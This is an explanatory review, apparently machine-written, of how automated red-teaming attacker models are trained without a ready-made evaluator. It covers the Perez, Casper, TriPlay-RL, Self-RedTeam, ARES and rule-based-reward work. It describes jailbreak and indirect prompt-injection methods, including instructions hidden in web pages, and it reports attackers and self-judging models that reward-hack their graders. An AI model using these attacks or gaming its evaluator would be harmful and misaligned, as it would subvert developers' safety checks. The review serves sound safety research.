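# Training red-teaming models without a pre-existing evaluator

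## How red-teaming models are trained, and why an evaluator may be missing

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before a hostile user does. When the system is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, the attack is usually text, such as a question, a role-play or an instruction hidden in a web page that the model will read. The attack works if the model produces something its developers wanted to prevent, such as abuse, a private phone number or malicious code. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) also count the repair as part of red teaming, in which developers update the model so that it stops failing in the ways they found.

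Their own red team was 324 crowdworkers, whom they paid to talk to AI assistants and try to make them behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks and, after each conversation, rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. This approach was limited because about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and because people are slow. Slowness is the main reason OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives for training a model to do the attacking. But using people had the advantage that whoever wrote an attack could also read the reply and tell whether it had worked.

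A red-teaming model, or attacker, is a language model that developers train to write adversarial prompts in place of a human writer. The model it attacks is called the target. An evaluator then judges the target's replies. The evaluator may be a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), a second language model prompted to act as judge, an ordinary program, or a person. Most training methods assume that a working evaluator already exists, so training becomes difficult when there isn't one.

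### The training loop

In each training cycle, the attacker receives an instruction, often with a goal stated in words, and writes a prompt. The target answers it, and the evaluator scores the answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score as a reward, adjusting the attacker's weights to make well-rewarded prompts more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. This requires only the target's text, so it also works on models whose internals the red team cannot see. The target stays fixed in many set-ups, but in others, such as *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), it trains alongside the attacker, as a defender with its own rewards.

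Written out, training looks for the attacker that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the attacker, x a prompt that it writes, y the target's reply and r(x, y) the reward. E is the average over many prompts and replies, and also over goals if the attacker receives them. The second term penalizes the attacker for moving away from π₀, the model from which training started, and β sets the weight of this penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker has moved. It is the average, over prompts that the attacker writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the prompt's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The result is zero if the two models are identical and large if the attacker keeps writing text that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

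The penalty keeps the prompts close to ordinary language. It also partly prevents mode collapse, in which the attacker converges on one or a few kinds of attack. The formula does not specify where r comes from.

### The assumption in the first experiments

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set the pattern that later work follows or reacts against. They assume a function r(x, y) that predicts whether output y to prompt x is harmful, such as a classifier for offensive language or a short program that looks for US social security numbers.

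Perez and colleagues targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to generate the attacks. They fine-tuned a smaller Gopher as the classifier, using an existing collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Before any training, the attacker generated half a million questions, and the classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had drawn those replies, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. The attacker therefore received about 0.7 for a reply at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 for one at p = 0.99. It received −3 for output without a question mark.

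They tried three strengths of the KL penalty, with a weight α on the penalty and 1 − α on the part of the training loss that pursues reward:

| Attacker | Replies the classifier marked offensive | Similarity of the questions (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |

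Self-BLEU measures how much wording each question shares with the others, so a higher figure means less variety. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because 78% of the attacker's prompts contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The problem persists with newer models and algorithms. When Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker for success alone in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker's success rate rose, but the spread of its attacks fell to about 0.6 of the untrained model's.

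The table has a less obvious weakness, which is that the classifier that rewarded the attacker also produced the percentages. The 42.3% is therefore an attack success rate (ASR) according to the same evaluator that the attacker had trained against. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased. People can check the replies that a classifier flags and discard the false alarms, but the failures it misses are worse because nobody looks at them.

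Perez and colleagues had the untrained attacker write 100,000 questions asking for social security numbers, and a program checked the chatbot's replies for digits in the right format. It found them in 1,006 replies, which contained 825 distinct numbers. Only 32 of these numbers were in the chatbot's training data, and 31 of the 32 looked fake, as 123-45-6789 does. Matching a pattern takes little compute and needs no labelled examples, but here it found at most one real number leaked from the training data.

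In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object to relying on an existing evaluator. If it can already recognise failures efficiently, developers could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, and red teaming adds little. I think this understates what Perez and colleagues gained from red teaming, since they traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training corpus, which an output filter would not have revealed. But the objection does show that red teaming is most useful where no good filter exists, and in those cases the function r(x, y) doesn't exist either.

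### Group-relative policy optimization

The algorithm that Perez and colleagues used has a component that learns to predict the reward, so that each update can depend on whether an attack did better or worse than expected. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops this component. It samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Recent work on attackers that uses GRPO includes *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), Tava and *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

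Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts for one goal, and the evaluator gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each attack's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- successful attacks: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- failed attacks: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the two successful prompts more probable and every token in the six failures less probable. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how much a single step can change the attacker.

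With one success in eight instead of two, the successful attack's advantage rises to +2.65. That is sensible if the success is real. But if the evaluator mistakenly gave the 1 to an attack that achieved nothing, training reinforces that attack as strongly as a group of eight allows.

If all eight attacks fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Only the KL term still acts on the model, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes, and it pulls the model back towards where it started.

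*Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that a group provides no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With eight attacks per group, that is about 10% at p = 0.25 and about 74% at p = 0.037, the success rate of the untrained attacker in Perez and colleagues' experiment. Sampling 64 attacks per goal, as *DeepSeekMath* did with its mathematics questions, would reduce the 74% to about 9% but require eight times as many calls to the target. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on mathematics problems and found it in 28–45% of training batches. Runs where it was more common early on ended with lower accuracy, and the usual training curves did not show the problem. These percentages may not apply to red teaming, but the formula does, and a well-defended target with a strict yes-or-no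 evaluator is close to its worst case.

A graded reward helps because it can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but GRPO responds to any difference in reward, whether or not it reflects the quality of the attack. Padmakumar and colleagues give a reward of −0.2 for output from which no attack can be extracted, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one. In a group with one malformed output and seven failed attacks, each failed attack receives an advantage of +0.38 and the malformed output receives −2.65, the same as if the gap in reward had been 1 instead of 0.2. The attacker learns from such a group how to format its output, but nothing about how to attack.

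### Why there may be no evaluator

When no evaluator exists, it is often because the goal is too new. Content-safety classifiers learn from examples of harmful content such as hate, sexual material and criminal advice. Padmakumar and colleagues point to goals that barely appear in such data, such as package hallucination and data exfiltration, neither of which requires offensive language. In package hallucination, a coding assistant recommends a software package that does not exist, and an outsider can then publish malicious code under that name. In data exfiltration, a model sends private information to an outside address.

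*AgentHazard* (2026) tests whether guard models, the classifiers that developers use to screen a language model's inputs and outputs, can detect harmful computer tasks split into steps that each look innocent. None flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. Given all the steps, the best flagged 27%. Three versions of one guard model, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all flagged between 15% and 17%, which suggests that a lack of suitable training examples limited them more than their size did. The guard models saw only the task descriptions, not the agent's later actions, so this was a harder test than grading a finished attack. Even so, a red team that relied on one of these guard models would have a weak evaluator.

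In other cases a classifier exists, but it was trained on the wrong kind of text. Casper and colleagues wanted an attacker that would make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. For comparison, they trained classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. The classifiers had moderate accuracy on claims they had not seen in training, correctly labelling about 78% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. But the attacker trained against them learned to produce toxic nonsense, which they reliably labelled false even though it made no claim at all. CREAK contained only claims, so the classifiers had not been trained to handle such text. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Perez and colleagues had earlier found a milder mismatch: off-the-shelf classifiers did poorly on chatbot replies if the classifiers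 ignored the preceding conversation.

Some tasks have too many goals for one grader. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) make this argument about indirect prompt injection in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in third-party material, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The instructions can ask for anything the user did not want, even just an answer in a different language. A classifier for harmful content would not detect a polite answer in the wrong language. Writing a separate grader by hand for each of several hundred goals would work, but it would bring back the labour that automation was supposed to save.

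Some evidence suggests that variety is a problem even among familiar harms. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested guard models on 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories, and concluded that different kinds of threat need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into one model. Unlike those 15 categories, the goals of prompt injection are not fixed in advance. A classifier that detects many kinds of harm also gives the attacker no reason to elicit more than one. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker could get its reward by eliciting only profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other harms.

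### What "evaluator-free" can mean

When a method claims to work without a pre-existing evaluator, the claim can mean quite different things.

Having no pre-existing evaluator can mean having none specific to the goal, which is the sense Padmakumar and colleagues use. During training, a general-purpose language model judges the target's replies, using a rubric that another language model has written from a description of the goal. They do without a specialised detector only during training, and assume that detectors will be available afterwards to test the finished attacker.

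A missing evaluator can mean that nothing judges what the output means. The reward may instead come from the probability that the target assigns to some chosen text, or from a program that checks whether a particular event occurred, such as a file leaving the system. The search for social security numbers is an example. It is entirely specific to its goal and was ready before any attack, so it is an evaluator by every other standard, but it involves no understanding of the reply. With this kind of reward, someone must specify beforehand exactly which text or event will count.

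It can also mean that no evaluator exists before the work begins. Casper and colleagues start with only an abstract idea of what failure looks like. They sample the target's outputs, have people label them, and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier then serves as an ordinary evaluator when they train the attacker.

A method that lacks an evaluator in any of these senses still needs information about which attacks succeed. If the reward were the same for every attack, the advantages in GRPO would all be zero. A random reward would push the attacker in no consistent direction, and a reward for novelty alone would train it to produce unusual attacks whether or not they worked. The information comes from people's labels, the information about malware or privacy already in a judge model, the target's own probabilities for a text that somebody chose, or a program that somebody wrote.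 The attacker will also train on any errors in this information.

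## Learning an evaluator during red teaming

Casper and colleagues started without an evaluator and built one from human labels, in a three-step procedure they called Explore, Establish and Exploit. Their experiments are dated, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 as targets, but they include a direct comparison between an evaluator built from fresh labels and one built from an existing dataset.

### Explore, Establish, Exploit

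In the Explore step, the red team samples many outputs from the target and picks a varied subset for labelling. A random subset would mostly contain whatever the target writes most often, and could miss a rare type of failure. Casper and colleagues converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the target's last layer, so that sentences the target processes in similar ways lie close together. They then grouped the embeddings into clusters and drew sentences from every cluster.

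In the Establish step, people choose a set of labels, including one for failure, and apply them to the subset. Failures were rare, so Casper and colleagues generated paraphrases to balance the classes. They then trained an ensemble of five classifiers on the labeled data.

The Exploit step uses the training loop from the previous section, with these classifiers as the evaluator. The attacker was GPT-2-large, and its reward was the classifiers' confidence that the target's output was harmful, plus a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. The bonus was needed to prevent mode collapse. In the experiment on false statements, an attacker trained without it wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

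The first test of the procedure used 80,000 sentences sampled from GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fewer than 1% of the sentences were toxic. An existing toxicity classifier labelled them in place of humans, and five new classifiers were trained on those labels. The new classifiers correctly labelled over 99% of non-toxic sentences and 76% of toxic ones. After training, the attacker's prompts produced text that the existing classifier labelled toxic 31% of the time. This shows that the steps work together and that the attacker had not merely fooled the five new classifiers. It doesn't show that the procedure can replace a missing evaluator, since the training labels came from an evaluator that already existed.

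### Fresh labels against borrowed ones

The second experiment used real human labels. The target was GPT-3-text-davinci-002, which has 175 billion parameters, and a statement counted as a failure if most people would know it to be false. Casper and colleagues prompted the model for interesting facts, filtered out text that didn't resemble factual claims, and paid contractors to label 20,000 statements, with two people judging each one. While exploring the samples, they found that many statements were opinions, or were too vague or obscure to label "true" or "false", so they added a third label, "neither".

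The labellers agreed on 60.5% of the statements. The final labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. Statements that one labeller called true and the other called false also went into "neither". They made up 11.7% of all statements, so about two thirds of that class consisted of disputed claims rather than text that both labellers found impossible to classify. This may be part of why the classifiers recognised only 19% of the "neither" statements in a validation set, compared with 90% of the true statements and 44% of the false ones.

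Casper and colleagues repeated the attack with two other sets of labels. One came from CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. For the other, they asked ChatGPT-3.5-turbo to label the same 20,000 statements.

| Source of the classifiers' labels | Original samples marked false | Outputs marked false under attack | What the attack elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 74% | Fragments about US politics, often resembling misinformation |
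| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text that made no true or false claim |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or strings of code-like nonsense |

Each row's percentages come from that row's own classifiers, so they cannot be used to rank the attackers. CREAK had the highest percentage, but its attacker failed at its task. Validation accuracy was no better a guide. The classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels correctly recognised 63% of the statements that ChatGPT had called false and 58% of those it had called neither. Both figures were higher than the corresponding ones for the human labels, yet the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were easier to exploit.

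The "neither" category cannot explain the whole difference, because ChatGPT also used it, for 38% of the statements. The trouble may have started with ChatGPT's labels, which matched the human labels on only 54% of the statements. People agreed with fewer than half of its "false" labels.

The result with human labels is also weaker than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues report no human labels for the outputs that the attacker elicited, many of which were broken sentences. Politics was almost absent from the training data, where no statement labelled false mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. The researchers infer that the classifiers had generalised to political falsehoods. But the classifiers may have been unreliable on unfamiliar text, and the attacker may have found a less offensive way to exploit them than it found with CREAK. Having people label a few hundred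 of the outputs would have helped to settle this.

### What followed

The procedure needed 40,000 human judgements for one target and one type of failure. Much of the later work relied instead on better ready-made evaluators. In experiments for *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), for example, a hate-speech classifier gave high rewards to prompts that did not draw toxic replies from the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat, so the researchers switched to Meta's guard model, Llama Guard.

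Other researchers kept the idea of training an evaluator but replaced the human labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Self-Taught Evaluators, a method in which a model writes a good and a deliberately worse response to each instruction. The model then judges the pair and learns from its own reasoning when its verdict matches the intended order. People wrote the instructions, but nobody has to label the responses because the way each pair was made determines the right answer. More generally, the survey says that such methods depend on whatever evidence still anchors the evaluator. It is useful to look for that evidence in red-teaming systems that train the evaluator along with the rest of the system.

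### Training all three roles

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that Casper and colleagues still needed people to set up the evaluator. They train an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn, and claim to need almost no manual annotation. All three start as copies of the same Qwen3 model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The attacker trains for 200 steps while the others stay fixed, then the defender for 50, then the evaluator for 50, and the cycle repeats. Each phase uses GRPO.

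The attacker starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, an existing benchmark, and learns to disguise them using nine techniques. Its reward can be written as

R = Σ wᵢRᵢ + R_sem − P_div

Here Rᵢ depends on how the evaluator classifies the reply from model i, and wᵢ is that model's weight. The attacker faces several models besides the defender so that it does not specialise in one opponent. R_sem rewards attacks that keep the meaning of the original request, as determined by a separate judge, and P_div penalises attacks that resemble earlier successful ones.

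The defender receives −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful reply. The evaluator classifies each reply into one of these categories, so its errors affect both players.

The evaluator learns to assign the same three classes to prompts and replies from the contest. Several outside models vote on whether each reply is safe, further models then judge whether it is useful, and the evaluator trains to match the majority label. This largely removes human labelling from the loop, but the method still depends on pre-existing evaluators, which now label the new evaluator's training data instead of scoring the attacks directly.

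Tan and colleagues tested the attacker with GPT-5.2 as judge instead of their own evaluator. After 16 cycles, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's ASR had risen from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B, from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model of the same size, and from 60% to 90% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. After ten cycles, the ASR against the 14-billion-parameter defender on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6%, while the defender's scores on reasoning tests changed little.

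The evaluator's results are harder to interpret. On a test set of 3,000 replies, training raised accuracy from 48.2% to 56.2% for the smallest model, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the middle one and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the largest. Tan and colleagues don't explain why the largest model started so far ahead. They built the test set by asking Qwen3-8B to write an unsafe reply, a refusal and a helpful reply to each prompt, and discarded cases where a second labelling system disagreed with the intended class. This filtering removes many ambiguous replies, and the test set doesn't contain the replies that a trained attacker elicits, so a good score is weak evidence that the evaluator stays accurate as the attacker improves.

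They also retrained the attacker without the diversity penalty, without the three-role loop, and without both. After four cycles, or equivalent training, the results were:

| Training | Diversity score | ASR against Nemotron-Nano-8B | ASR against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and diversity penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Diversity penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
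| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

(The text of *TriPlay-RL* gives the last figure as 2.8%, while its table has 0.2%.) Without the loop, the attacker became very good at beating the weaker target but almost useless against the stronger one. Tan and colleagues call the full system's success high against both, which overstates the 6.6% result, especially since the attacker had trained against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

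These runs don't show whether training the evaluator helped, because removing the loop stopped both the defender's and the evaluator's training. No run froze only the evaluator while the two players kept learning. Such a run might have done just as well, since the evaluator had 14 billion parameters and was already 97% accurate on the test set.

### One model playing both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, which trains a single model to write attacks and to answer them. The evaluator stays fixed during training. In each role, the model reasons privately before writing the text its opponent sees. This method is called self-play, and AlphaZero used it to learn chess and Go.

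A separate classifier, WildGuard, decides who wins. It labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. If h is the reward for a harmless reply and f is the reward for handling refusal correctly, the defender receives:

- h + f for refusing a harmful prompt, or for giving a harmless answer to a benign one;
- h − f for refusing a benign prompt, or for giving a harmless answer to a harmful one without refusing;
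- −h − f for giving a harmful answer to a harmful prompt.

The attacker receives the opposite amount. Both roles also get a small reward for correct formatting, and the attacker gets another for preserving the intent of its starting prompt.

Liu and colleagues make half of the 26,000 starting prompts benign. If every prompt were harmful, the defender could always receive the maximum, h + f, by refusing everything. It would learn nothing about telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the attacker could never win. The attacker rewrites some of the benign prompts to look suspicious while keeping them innocent, and wins if the defender refuses. A defender that refuses everything averages h, because it gets h + f on the harmful half and h − f on the benign half, while a defender that can tell them apart gets h + f on both.

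On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, training reduced the ASR against Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training a defender on a fixed collection of attacks, with the same additional fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, reduced it only to 50.5%. The defender is unlikely to have achieved the whole reduction by learning to exploit WildGuard, which scored these replies, because the ASR also fell with other evaluators. Under PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly refines its prompts, the ASR fell from 21.8% to 10.8% when scored by HarmBench's classifier. Under X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, it fell only from 76% to 66% when scored by GPT-4o.

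Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from a different guard model, Qwen3Guard. On WildJailbreak, again with WildGuard as evaluator, this model's ASR was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for a model trained on WildGuard's rewards. If the improvement had come from exploiting WildGuard, training with a different evaluator should have raised the ASR. These checks concern only the defender, so they do not establish how many of the attacker's wins during training were real.

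Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort them by tactic, 86.3% of the attacks from an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. OpenAI likewise found that attackers trained alone did worse against unfamiliar defenders and were more prone to mode collapse.

### What an opponent cannot supply

Despite these results, self-play still needs an evaluator. AlphaZero needed no human judge because the rules of chess determine exactly who has won. Tan and colleagues point out that safety has no equally clear winning condition, and argue that a fixed evaluator is therefore inadequate. That may be right, but the lack of a clear winning condition makes the evaluator more important to self-play.

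Liu and colleagues give a theorem that makes the dependence precise. Suppose the evaluator gives −1 to an unsafe reply and at least 0 to a safe one, including a refusal. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. The defender could then get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

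The proof does not depend on what "unsafe" means. If the evaluator gave −1 to any reply containing a semicolon and 0 to everything else, the same argument would show that the equilibrium defender never writes semicolons. Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the reward model and that training may not reach an equilibrium. Even with perfect self-play, the defender could still produce any harmful reply that the evaluator misclassifies as safe, and the attacker would not be rewarded for eliciting it.

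The opponent does keep the attacker's task difficult. With a yes-or-no reward, GRPO gets no signal from a group of attacks that all succeed. An attacker with the 98.2% success rate in the last row of the *TriPlay-RL* table would succeed on all eight attacks in a group about 86% of the time. At 85.4%, the rate for the full system, this falls to about 28%. The actual rewards in *TriPlay-RL* have more components, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show why a defender that learns can keep an attacker learning. A defender that improves too quickly causes the opposite problem, because every attack in a group then fails.

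An opponent also makes progress harder to interpret. A falling ASR during self-play could mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has got worse. The score can also be misleading. In *ACEA*, which presents a tool for running such contests, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran thirty rounds with a deliberately minimal defence in front of a target. The defence got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the target refused every attack by itself.

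Other self-play red-teaming systems also use an outside evaluator. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), one model again plays both roles, but a separate judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 using written guidelines. *MAGIC* (2026) compares its method with Self-RedTeam, which it describes as relying on an external safety judge.

A model trained on its own judgments can get better at passing them without becoming more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that was correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When the researchers instead rewarded answers for matching the known solution, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's pass rate barely moved. The inflation was weaker in a Llama model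 that was initially less likely to accept its own wrong answers. The researchers could see the gap because the problems had known solutions, but a red team without an evaluator would have seen only the rising pass rate.

### Drift and repair

An evaluator that trains on the players' outputs could avoid some of this because its training data includes the newest attacks, but whether it does depends on where the labels come from. If the evaluator labels its own training data, its mistakes can become examples for the next round, and its standard can drift as the players change. In *TriPlay-RL*, the outside models prevent this drift if they label the new attacks correctly.

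Majority voting helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes. If three models each erred independently on 10% of replies, the majority would be wrong on 2.8%. If all three erred on the same 10%, voting would not reduce the error rate. An attacker rewarded for apparent success will tend to find those shared errors. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation errors may grow from one cycle to the next and recommend external validation.

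In *ARES* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues offer a partial answer by attacking the evaluator as well as the target. The evaluator is the reward model, which scores replies when developers train a chatbot. An uncensored language model, which they prompt but do not train, writes an adversarial request together with a harmful reply and a safe one. The target answers the request, and a separate judge rates the harm in its answer from 0 to 5. The reward model also scores the replies. This separates cases where only the target fails from those where only the reward model fails, by scoring harmful text highly. Sometimes both fail, and ordinary training would then not correct the target.

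Liang and colleagues first fine-tune the reward model to prefer the safe reply in the cases it got wrong, and only then use it to train the target on the requests that had drawn harmful answers. The order matters because training the target with the original reward model could reinforce the behaviour it was supposed to remove. They also mix in ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In a test, leaving out those harmless requests raised the share of safe requests that the target wrongly refused from 10% to 19%.

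Their target was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. On HarmBench, the share of replies that the judge rated completely safe rose from 75% to 95%. When they used data from the same attack method but repaired only the target, not the reward model, the share was 86%. The two runs used different amounts of data, so repairing the reward model may not explain the whole gap, but *TriPlay-RL* lacks this kind of evidence for repairing an evaluator.

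*ARES* still needs a judge outside the loop to recognise the reward model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues checked theirs on 100 replies from the search for failures. Three security researchers agreed with all of its "safe" ratings and, on average, with 96% of its "unsafe" ones. This is much better than ChatGPT's 54% agreement with people in 2023, but that task was deciding whether a claim is common knowledge, which may be harder than deciding whether a reply is harmful. The final target trained against the repaired reward model rather than the judge, which gave it less opportunity to exploit the judge directly. But the judge had selected the failures to repair and also scored the final safety tests.

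After the repair, Liang and colleagues ran the search again, and the share of attacks that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Both searches relied on the judge to detect failures, so both figures would exclude any type of harm that it consistently missed.

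## Attack goals generated together with their success criteria

The evaluators in the previous section each applied one definition of failure, such as an unsafe reply or a false statement, to everything the target wrote. Beutel and colleagues instead give each attack goal its own evaluator. A language model writes each goal together with a criterion that the target's reply must meet for the goal to count as achieved. A judge then checks replies against that criterion. The method needs no goal-specific labels or classifiers, but it does need a judge that can reliably answer simple questions about a text.

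The researchers generated goals to vary the attacks as well as to evaluate them. Reinforcement learning is prone to mode collapse, while a model that is only prompted to attack writes varied prompts that mostly fail. The researchers therefore relied on the list of goals for variety and used reinforcement learning only to make the attacks work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which announced the method, argues more broadly that stronger models can help brainstorm goals, judge success and measure how much attacks differ.

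### Writing the pairs

For prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo two sample pairs, each with an instruction and its success criterion, and asked for 200 more that were random, irrelevant and diverse. One sample paired the instruction "say you have won a car" with the criterion "mentions winning a car". They used similar requests to generate phrases for the target model to repeat, questions to answer, web addresses to link to and styles to imitate, such as a pirate's.

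The goals for unsafe content were based on an Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. For each request in the dataset, a language model wrote a goal and a success criterion, following a few worked examples. It was instructed to make the criteria specific, for example "explains in detail how to embezzle money" rather than "explains how to commit a crime".

Even some of the sample criteria are loose. In one example, the goal is to obtain a named senator's address and the criterion is "gives an address", which an office address or an invented one would satisfy. Another criterion is that the response mentions winning a car, which a target would satisfy even if it noticed the injected instruction and warned the user about a suspicious claim of winning one. Beutel and colleagues describe no step in which people check the generated criteria, so an attacker could be rewarded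 for attacks that meet the criterion without achieving the goal.

### From a goal to a reward

A harmless goal from the paper is to persuade the user to exercise daily, with the criterion "urges daily exercise". Training on it works as follows:

1. The attacker receives the instruction and an example attack, which is little more than the instruction addressed to any AI that reads it.
2. The attacker writes its own version.
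3. A program inserts this text into a web page that the target reads while answering a user's unrelated question.
4. The target answers the user.
5. The judge receives the answer and the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" The reward for success is the probability that the judge gives to "yes".

Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so this probability is available without asking the judge for a score. With invented figures, an answer that tells the user to exercise every day might get 0.95, one that mentions the benefits of walking 0.2, and one that ignores the injection 0.01. A strict yes-or-no reward would give the last two 0, which is a particular problem against a well-defended target. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gave prompt-injection attacks a reward of 1 if the reply carried out the injected task and 0 otherwise. With standard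 GRPO, the average reward against one strong defence stayed near zero.

Small differences in probability can also be noise. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that a judge's probability of "yes" could fluctuate when the rule was unrelated to the text and the judge could answer only "yes" or "no". Adding "irrelevant" as a third answer made the ratings steadier. Most failed injections produce an ordinary answer that is likewise unrelated to the attack goal, and GRPO would magnify the fluctuations in their scores.

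OpenAI calls a question of this kind a rule-based reward. The idea builds on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, whose developers had people check conversations against written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead of people in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. To train a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests without lecturing the user, they split that policy into short statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply criticises the user". The reward was a weighted sum whose terms included the probability that each statement was true. They observed that models judge narrow statements more accurately than they apply a whole policy at once, which supports giving each goal a narrow criterion.

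Mean accuracy rose with the judge's size, from 44% for the smallest of four models, worse than a coin toss, to 94% for the largest. Mu and colleagues also labelled 518 replies by hand and used those labels to adjust the wording of their questions. Beutel and colleagues had thousands of criteria and labelled replies for none of them. Their method depends on the judge answering untested questions correctly, and they do not report how often it did.

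### Why prompt injection needs a criterion for each goal

In indirect prompt injection, the same reply can be right for one user and wrong for another. Advice to exercise daily is a good answer to a question about sleeping better, but if the user asked for a train timetable, it suggests that somebody has hijacked the model. A general grader of replies cannot tell these cases apart.

A generated criterion avoids the problem by checking for one thing, chosen in advance, that the user had no reason to want. The judge isn't given the user's request, so the attack goal must be unrelated to that request. If the goal were to make the target urge daily exercise and the user had asked about fitness, the target could do so without having read the injection, and the attacker would still receive the reward. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for random goals makes such coincidences rare, but it also makes the goals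 unlike those of a real attacker, who might well want to influence the answer to the user's question.

Beutel and colleagues believed their method was the first automated one for red teaming against indirect prompt injection. Its attack goals were mild and concerned only the text of the reply. OpenAI later trained an attacker for GPT-Red on goals such as leaking simulated private data and running untrusted code. It counted the earlier work among methods with narrow goals and few environments.

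### Rewards for staying close and for moving away

Success is only one part of the reward. The whole formula is:

R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length

R_example measures how close the attack is to the example in the attacker's prompt. A separate model converts both texts into embeddings, and the cosine similarity between them passes through an S-shaped function. A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.82, 0.75 gives 0.5, and 0.6 gives 0.18. The examples differ from goal to goal, so an attacker that stays near them cannot use one attack for every goal.

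R_length reduces the reward for long attacks by up to half, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text. The researchers also considered short attacks more useful to find, since real people are more likely to come up with them.

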